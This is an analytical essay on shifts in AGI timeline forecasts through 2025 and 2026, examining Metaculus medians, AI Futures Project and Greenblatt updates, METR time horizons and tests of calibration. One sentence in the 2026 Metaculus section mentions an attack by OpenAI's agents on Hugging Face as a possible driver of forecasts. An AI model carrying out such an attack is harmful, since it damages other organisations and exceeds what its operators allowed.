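Most of the dates and reasons below come from the AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI in the TED-AI sense. In the table, a year without a month means the middle of that year, which is the project's convention. Greenblatt's figure is his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029, and Jurkovic's is how long he expects it to take until AI can do most remote jobs.

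| Forecaster | Date | Move | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 1 year later | Gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 1 year earlier | Early dates from his own models |
| Jurkovic | Probably spring 2025 | 3 years' wait to 4 | METR's time horizons |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2 years later | Model corrections; AI tools slowing people down |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | 25% to 15% | No unusually fast progress |
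| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | 1.5 years later | Agreed with Greenblatt |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | 6 months later | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2 years later | First results of the new model |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | 5 months later | Mostly followed the new model |

Lifland cited his own models for every update, in either direction. Kokotajlo more often cited AI progress, but one of his updates followed a conversation with Greenblatt and another followed a model built by his own group. Eight of the nine rows belong to three people who had worked on the same forecast, so the table is closer to a record of one long discussion than to nine independent judgements.

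### Wiblin's explanation

Rob Wiblin's podcast episode of 29 January 2026 is the main published attempt to explain the whole swing. He cites excitement about reasoning models, which suddenly did many things earlier models had failed at, along with confident company leaders and the huge audience for *AI 2027*. He thinks the hype ran somewhat ahead of what people believed. Even the scenario's writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story.

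He first explains the reversal by saying that reasoning did not generalise to tasks such as booking a flight. He then argues that much of the gain from reasoning models was a one-off, because companies could let a model think for a minute instead of hardly at all, but there weren't enough chips in the world to give it 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Following Ord, he attributes more than two thirds of the improvement to longer thinking.

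Wiblin applies the same point to METR's graph. Models completed longer tasks partly because they used far more computation, and some agents cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. Another tenfold increase in computation would make little economic sense. Companies could spend more on reinforcement learning instead, but models learned so little from it per unit of computation that another thousandfold increase was out of reach.

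Forecasters also gave more weight to several older doubts. AI was much less capable in most workplaces than its demonstrations suggested, and it didn't learn on the job. Automating software engineering might not speed up AI research much, because AI companies also need people to choose and interpret experiments. Even a company whose AI wrote 90% to 95% of its code might need all that help just to maintain its previous pace, because the remaining discoveries were harder.

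Wiblin measures the result by the strong Metaculus question. Its forecast moved by 28 months, which he rounds up to two and a half years and considers a fair reflection of the mood in the industry. He starts from the beginning of 2025, when the winter dip was already under way, so his figure doesn't account for the median before o3 or the February low.

He isn't confident in his explanation, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up before. If they did so again, the limits of reasoning models would be a poor reason to expect slower progress. He says that everyone inside and outside the companies can only speculate about whether they will.

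The episode also contains evidence against his argument about cost. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1. A year later it reached the same score for $11 per question. A cost that falls about 400-fold in a year isn't much of a barrier, though this drop doesn't make unlimited thinking affordable.

In an update the following month, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that several AI researchers had raised another objection. They argued that comparing how much computation training methods use per unit of learning misses that reinforcement learning gave models abilities that more thinking time could not. Older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think, but reinforcement learning made tasks of several hours possible.

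Wiblin's account probably describes well what informed people were discussing by the end of 2025, but its timing is a problem as an explanation of what moved the Metaculus median. General doubts about agents were around early enough, but Ord's detailed case appeared after the median had reached August 2033. His case may have given people better reasons for a view they already held.

### What the Metaculus crowd said

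The forecasters explained very little of their reasoning in the comments. Between the copy of 20 September and Metaculus' copy of 30 October, the weak question's median shifted by four months, from 13 June to 17 October 2027, while the number of comments rose only from 559 to 565. Even if all six new comments were about the change, they are too few to show what about 1,700 forecasters were thinking.

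Metaculus also lists "key factors" that members vote on. By the end of October, the leading factor on the weak question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 27 votes. An AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, apparently a joke, was second with 22. Reliable agents that can complete more than 50 steps had one vote. The list labels the war as making AGI earlier and the reliable agents as making it later, and both labels seem backwards. The list does not include o3, GPT-5 or METR.

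The forecasts are too inconsistent to reveal a shared line of reasoning. In the October copy, members expected weak AGI in October 2027 and superintelligence 32.8 months later, which implies about July 2030. Yet the median for strong AGI was June 2033, about three years after the implied date for superintelligence. These three forecasts would be hard to reconcile if one person held them all, though medians of different questions don't have to add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence.

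According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus' AGI forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. Such people probably read the same newsletters and test the same models, so they may react together to a release that the wider public hardly notices. A large move in the median could therefore reflect one widely shared reaction rather than 1,800 independent opinions.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

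People usually explain why they changed their minds after the fact, and they don't always remember their reasons. In his record of past forecasts, Lifland wrote that he had forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Other forecasters may have moved for similar reasons and later attributed the change to whatever evidence was available.

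The few people who publish their reasons may also be unrepresentative. People who build forecasting models tend to attribute their changes to models, while programmers are more likely to mention coding tools. The same events also moved some people's forecasts earlier rather than later. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's January post had a median of about 2032 or 2033 and thought it might have moved a year earlier during 2025, citing how cheaply AI had reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and the greater computing power expected by 2035.

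Forecasts can swing further than the evidence justifies because forecasters read one another. When one respected person publishes a later date for AGI, others may count it as new evidence, even though it is based on the same model releases they have already considered. 80,000 Hours wrote that discussion of AI has "a pronounced boom-bust cycle", and that the shift from urgency in February 2025 to calm in October had probably gone too far.

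The timing of changes in the crowd's forecast is better evidence of their causes than forecasters' own explanations. Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the winter dip, judging by that timing. The passage of time probably explains a good part of the later move, perhaps six to 17 of the 40 months. Disappointment with agents and then with GPT-5 best explains most of the rest, but the evidence is circumstantial, and new members may have contributed as much as either disappointment.

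It is clearer which evidence moved the named forecasters, because we can consider what each would have predicted without it. If GPT-5 had managed eight-hour tasks, Greenblatt would have had little reason to lengthen his timeline. Lifland's models would have needed much the same corrections even if the agents of 2025 had been excellent, although better agents would have offset some of the delay. Kokotajlo was influenced by both men, and without the new model he would probably have kept the somewhat earlier date his intuition suggested.

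## 2026: dates move earlier again

Wiblin (2026) admits in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that opinion had already turned by the time he published his January explanation of the longer timelines. In December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers were using Claude Opus 4.5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and many said they could finally leave it alone with a substantial project. Karpathy, who had dismissed agents as "slop" in October, wrote two months later that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He was talking about programming and gave no new date for AGI.

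### The Metaculus medians

The first three values below for the strong question come from Wiblin's January episode and from copies of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved in February and March. The other values come from later copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of reading | Strong question | Wait (years) | Weak question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | – |
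| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | – |
| End of March 2026 | August 2032 | 6.4 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 | 23 August 2028 |
| Undated, after 15 May 2026 | 8 November 2030 | – | 3 September 2027 |

Between January and July, the strong median moved 13 months earlier. The passage of time alone would have pushed it later, so members' views must have changed by more than that, or new members must have expected earlier dates. Part of the first drop may be an artefact of a suspected cut in the question's range. The chart in the February copy ends in 2079, which fits such a cut. If Metaculus made it in February, it could explain most of the fall from November 2033 to April 2033, but not the next seven months' fall, because the March chart has the same range.

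That second fall took 17 days, and the question had 650 comments both before and after it. As in 2025, the members changed their forecasts without saying why.

The weak question's median moved later instead, from October 2027 in October 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. Weak AGI was therefore still forecast to be about two years away, as it had been in December 2024.

The last row is harder to interpret because its copy of the Metaculus question list is undated. The copy must be later than 15 May 2026, because it shows a question about Italian gas storage on that day as resolved. Its lower quartile for weak AGI is 23 September 2026. In the summer of 2025, that quartile was four or five months after the day of the reading. A similar gap would put this copy in late spring, before the July one. If the copy is from the autumn, members were still giving a quarter of their probability to dates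 that had passed, which is possible because old forecasts stay active for years on the site.

If the undated copy is the newer one, the strong median moved almost two years earlier in little more than two months, about as sharply as after o3. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July or the release of GPT-6 Astra in September might explain such a move, but neither explanation has much support while the order of the readings is unsettled. There is good evidence for a fall of about a year since January, but not yet for a fall of three years.

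The undated forecast for strong AGI has an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036. In August 2025 the range was November 2027 to December 2041. The upper quartile moved five years earlier and the lower one slightly later, so members mostly took probability away from distant dates, as they had in the winter of 2024–25. They also expected superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, or about January 2030. That is ten months before their date for strong AGI, down from three years.

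### METR's revised tasks and the top of the scale

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and of Claude Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In March, METR made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at that rate.

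Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. It might therefore not have been able to distinguish a model with a true horizon of 16 hours from one with a true horizon of 64 hours, a difference of two doublings, or about six months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

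Wiblin mentions a rule of thumb that METR uses for tasks at a model's 50% horizon. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company can't turn a 50% horizon into reliable work just by running the agent again.

### The AI Futures Project's April update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, in the TED-AI sense, moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

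The update gives several reasons, and they aren't all the same kind of evidence:

- The forecasters switched to METR's revised suite, on which the trend was faster.
- They added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend since 2024.
- Partly as a result, they shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Both are still more cautious than METR's 89 days.
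- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. Suppose the best 80% horizon is one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at 4. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the 50 months to 44. The faster trend therefore saves 19 months and the lower requirement saves six. The real model gives a smaller total, partly because it usually makes later doublings quicker.

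Lifland's forecast suggests the same thing. The update lists no cut in the horizon he requires, but his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's cut to the target is also the change a sceptic would question first, because Opus 4.6 counts both as a point on the trend and as a reason for the cut. Counting it twice is reasonable if the model was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, but nobody had measured that usefulness well.

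The forecasters also mentioned that Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies were predicting, in private as well as in public, that research would be automated even earlier than the AI Futures Project expected. The project gave this a little weight, because if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

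### Greenblatt on work that is easy to check

Greenblatt made a similar change that month, raising his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). That put it back near the 25% he had given at the beginning of 2025.

Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, but he was more impressed by what agents could do on very large software projects that are easy to check. On such projects, an agent can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision along the way rarely matters, because the tests expose it. Companies can also train models more easily on this kind of work.

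Greenblatt tried this with two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance and had to remind them to keep going. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

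He estimated that the 50% horizon on easily checked software work was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be four times as long. But he didn't think better software around the model would close most of that gap, since METR's remaining tasks expose real weaknesses. Agents' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general abilities. Little AI research is also both easy and cheap to check, because testing an idea often requires an expensive training run. So this large surprise only doubled his probability and didn't convince him that full automation was imminent.

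In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked Greenblatt how he could justify the change in his median. If the 80% horizon doubled every 125 days, models would reach month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than he had forecast after GPT-5. Yet his median for full automation had moved about two years earlier. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in AI research and an earlier start to superexponential growth. The trend itself therefore explained only about a quarter of the shift, and the rest came from how he expected the trend to change. He added that his views weren't very stable, and that another week of thought had moved them somewhat later again.

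He gave a median of early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the idea behind this milestone, had a median of early 2030 for a comparable one.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

By August, the AI Futures Project was less willing to rely on time horizons. The forecasters couldn't agree on how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and they preferred the second.

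The simple version of the speed-up method assumes that the gain in programmers' speed from AI has a constant doubling time. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the gain is *u* − 1. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same calculation to other starting values, counting from mid-August 2026.

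| Present speed-up | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The first two rows use the range from METR's repeated developer study, which METR considered an underestimate. The last row uses an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Switching between these sources moves the date by more than two and a half years, so this method shifts the disagreement from the target to the starting point.

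The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. AI Futures Project lengthened the resulting doubling time from 2 to 3.5 months to correct for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

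Kokotajlo guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and he became somewhat more confident when all three methods gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for every method, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed, so the agreement is mildly encouraging at most.

Overall, the August timelines were only "slightly shorter" than April's. The project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in its earlier assessment, though it had since dropped some older predictions from the comparison. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. For this reason, Kokotajlo set his forecast earlier than the model's, but only by one month. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He gave a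 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. The project had previously been unclear about this. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore forecast a later date, even if they agree with every number in the model.

### What Wiblin took back

Wiblin said in July that his own timeline had shortened by about a year. In January, he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 but thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he could imagine it in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028.

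Wiblin didn't count METR's graph as a reason to shorten his timelines, because horizons had doubled every four months, as he expected. The AI Futures Project had expected a doubling every 5.5 months and treated much the same data as a main reason to shorten its timelines. Wiblin was surprised that useful agents had arrived about a year early, and by Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research, a jump in capabilities with Mythos, and revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May. Erdil, who prefers to measure progress by revenue, had expected AI companies to reach that scale only in 2028 or 2029, so this is evidence against his long timeline.

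Wiblin also withdrew part of his January argument that longer reasoning was making AI uneconomical. Redwood Research found that a successful run on METR's tasks still cost about 3% of what a person would charge. Models were writing far more, but mostly because they were doing longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more. Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

He still thought AGI might well take until the mid-2030s. Agents were still poor at messy work such as running a shop, and the earlier doubts about generalisation and scarce computing power remained unresolved. By 2030, AI would also be using so much of the world's chip production that companies could no longer expand by taking chips from other industries.

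### Forecasters who kept later dates

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published dates of well-known forecasters and finds that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who see no reason to change their forecast rarely publish it again. Its author also admits to having a good idea of which way his next update will go, which means he should already have made it.

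In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March, Ord gave a much later median of 2038 for transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He argued that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

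On Ord's view, even the April changes were modest. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, which Ord reproduces, gave a 35% chance that AGI would arrive during the next four-year US presidential term, or about nine percentage points a year. Moving the median by a year and a half therefore shifts about 13 percentage points of probability. Someone can make that change and still agree with Ord that AGI may be decades away.

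The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also gave a late date in the spring, a median of 2050 under its demanding definition. In December, Patel had described himself as moderately bearish in the short term. His main claim was that a system without continual learning can't replace an employee, and agents' poor results at running shops and cafés in 2026 are consistent with that. But agents did become useful to programmers that year without any visible advance in continual learning, so its absence was a smaller obstacle to useful coding agents than many people had assumed.

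## Whether the 2025 updates were calibrated

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A person's AGI date is a single forecast, and nobody can score it until a system meets the definition.

So far the only result is that AGI hasn't arrived, which is very weak evidence about who was right in 2025. The lognormal curve for the strong Metaculus question on 4 February 2025, adjusted only for the passage of time, implies about an 11% chance of arrival between late October 2025 and late July 2026. The late October forecast, whose median was three years later than February's, implies 3% to 6%, depending on the assumed width of its curve. The question was still open in late July. The probability of this was 89% under the February forecast and 94% to 97% under the October one. Someone who had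 found the two equally believable should now favour October's by odds of less than 1.1 to 1.

Less direct checks are possible. Some forecasts about AI in 2025 have resolved, and METR's newer measurements can be compared with the trend forecasters expected. A series of revisions can also be tested for consistency with rational updating before the outcome is known.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

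Around the turn of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict various measures of AI progress for the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. They were probably quite similar to the people who changed their AGI forecasts during the year.

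| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

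The starting scores include o3's. On average, scores rose about 15% more than the median participant expected, and the participants were unusually optimistic. Anyone who pushed back their AGI date in 2025 because benchmarks had fallen short could cite only SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is a little rough because the RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July.

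Participants could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges contained it. That is almost perfect calibration, but it is weaker evidence than 684 independent forecasts would be, because the ranges cover only five outcomes. Coverage was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench, so one more surprise like Cybench would have made the group look overconfident.

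Survey participants did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their ranges contained it. The survey caused part of the error by giving a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median participant expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. From Epoch AI's starting value, that growth would have given about $22 billion, still well below the result.

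Customers paid far more for AI in 2025 than even optimists had predicted, which is some evidence against the view that AI turned out less useful that year than its benchmark scores implied. But people also pay for chatbots, so high revenue doesn't show that the agents worked.

Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risk in each of three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Such forecasts are usually judged by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the rating rose, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. The three medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to prove much, but the forecasters'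 success on benchmarks didn't carry over to these questions.

### Short and long timelines did equally well

Epoch AI also compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, where higher is better and the leaderboard runs from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The benchmark results of 2025 therefore gave little reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's. They also can't be used to test Erdil's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI.

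The survey contains one fairly clear case of overreaction. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. Participants went slightly too far but still ended up closer to the truth. Epoch AI's analyst overshot by more, writing in May that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and later blamed this partly on updating too much on o3. Metaculus members moved the strong question's median during the same weeks and may have made a similar mistake.

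Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this reversed the usual complaint that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded their scenario

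AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events up to early 2026. For each prediction, it estimated the pace of real-world progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Its overall estimate was about 65%.

The 65% figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Giving each category equal weight yields 58% to 66%, while giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight yields a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors rejected the higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than direct signs of what AI can do. That reason seems sensible, but the 65% is still partly a result of their choice of weights.

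The individual results were very uneven:

- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to reach 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April model that matched the scenario's dates. Against the faulty curve on the chart that titotal criticised, the pace was 66%.
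- The speed-up of AI research from AI tools was far behind schedule.

The last result mostly reflects a corrected starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's developer trial hadn't been published when *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario's estimate for early 2025 was too high. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that they had revised their view of the level of the speed-up much more than their view of its growth rate, so a grade based on growth alone would have been more favorable.

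At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months. The scenario's step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027, would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they moved that step to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The grade is therefore also a rough check on Kokotajlo's old forecast of 2027, and it suggests he was right to move to 2028 in February 2025. His later moves look less good. When the authors published the grade, their adjusted start date of mid-2028 was earlier than Kokotajlo's 2029 median for full coding automation and much earlier than Lifland's, which was in the early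 2030s. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%, and both men had moved their medians earlier.

This comparison deserves limited weight because the authors were grading their own work and a steady pace is only an assumption. The step to superintelligence also depends on the research speed-up, the part of the scenario furthest behind.

### Bets on AGI in 2025

Early in 2025, traders on Manifold gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving that year. Traders on Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and traders on Kalshi gave 24%. Lower estimates would have been more accurate.

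A forecaster who gave AGI a 1% chance was only modestly more accurate than the markets. That forecaster assigned 99% to the actual outcome, compared with 86% for Manifold, a ratio of 1.15. Polymarket's 27% left 73% for the actual outcome, which gives a ratio of 1.36. The two ratios can't simply be multiplied, because the bets were on closely related events.

Some individuals made bolder claims. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and rates it mostly false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the same date, meaning an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. That prediction was also false. But people remember bold predictions because they are bold, so a list like this can't show how well forecasters did in general.

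### Greenblatt's trend and METR's measurements

After GPT-5, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, a claim that was easier to test than his AGI probabilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 182 days after GPT-5, in early February 2026. Greenblatt's rate implies a horizon of about 7.5 hours by then, but METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

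The table shows the same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5, on both versions of METR's task suite.

| Model | Task suite | Days after GPT-5 | 170-day trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 109 | 3.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | 109 | 5.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | 182 | 7.5 hours | 12.0 hours |

Opus 4.5 was well above Greenblatt's trend on the original suite, the only one that existed when he made his forecast. It was slightly below the trend on the revised suite, because the revision raised GPT-5's horizon much more than Opus 4.5's. All of the apparent error on the revised suite therefore comes from Opus 4.6.

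Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is very uncertain. METR first estimated it at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). A correction in March lowered the estimate to 12 hours. GPT-5's interval runs from about 2 to 8 hours, and extending both ends along Greenblatt's trend gives 4 to 17 hours for early February, so the corrected estimate is well within the range.

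METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried several other reasonable ways of calculating the figure:

- Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a few public machine-learning tasks, including one on which it always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
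- Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks lowers it to about 7 hours 38 minutes. The longest tasks in a noisy set tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated.
- Pretending that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers it to 9 hours, although this makes the model look better. Without those odd failures, the fitted curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% sooner.

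The first two results are almost exactly what Greenblatt's trend implies. The same adjustments make much less difference for most earlier models, including GPT-5, so they mostly lower the later end of the comparison. The check therefore can't establish that he was wrong. METR's author also considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations.

Another model provides some further evidence that the trend was too slow. The trend would have reached 16 hours around 10 August 2026, but METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, on 8 May, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Measurements at that level are unreliable, but two models in a row above the trend are stronger evidence than one.

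Cotra had a similar experience with a forecast from January 2026. Her median for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes how Opus 4.6 made this forecast look too cautious within weeks. She had extrapolated from the same data as everybody else and even allowed for some acceleration.

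### Revisions that nobody should see coming

A forecaster who knows today that they will raise a probability next month should raise it now. A rational forecaster's next revision can therefore be large, but its expected value is zero. This applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but not to a median date, which is expected to move later as long as AGI doesn't arrive.

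In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived a test from this property. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, become more certain.

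For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, so movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

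In general, when a probability changes from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). A rational forecaster's *p*′ equals *p* on average, so the expression averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved almost exactly as much as justified, after the researchers removed very short-term fluctuations. Moderate overreaction by individuals is therefore normal, but a large market can apparently avoid it.

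### The strong question's round trip

Fitting lognormal curves to the Metaculus forecasts gives probabilities of a strong AGI by the end of 2030. The October 2025 copy has no quartiles, so its curve uses the spread from earlier copies, which gives a probability of 38% to 40%. The last copy is undated, but its median is less than eight weeks before the end of 2030, so the probability is 51% whether the copy comes from spring or autumn 2026.

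| Forecast | Median | Chance by end of 2030 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Mid-2030 | 52% | 0.250 |
| Late October 2025 | May or June 2033 | 39% | 0.238 |
| 2026, undated | 8 November 2030 | 51% | 0.250 |

Movement is 0.13² + 0.12², or about 0.03, and uncertainty has not fallen. If the undated copy is older than the one from July 2026, the path has another downward step, to about 40%. Movement is then about 0.04, and uncertainty falls by about 0.01. In both cases, the aggregate's movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, which is the pattern that overreaction produces.

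However, one path can't prove overreaction. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rational updating with 95% confidence only if movement exceeds 5, or 2.69 with a more refined proof. Their simulations suggest the true cutoff is around 1.31, about 40 times the movement here.

A rational forecaster could quite easily go from 52% to 39% and back up to 51%. Someone at 39% whose probability will eventually go to 0% or 100% has up to a 76% chance of reaching 51% on the way, since 76% of 51 is 39. By the same reasoning, someone at 52% has up to a 79% chance of falling to 39%. The chance of both moves, one after the other, is therefore up to 60%. The chance of both within 20 months must be lower, but it doesn't have to be small.

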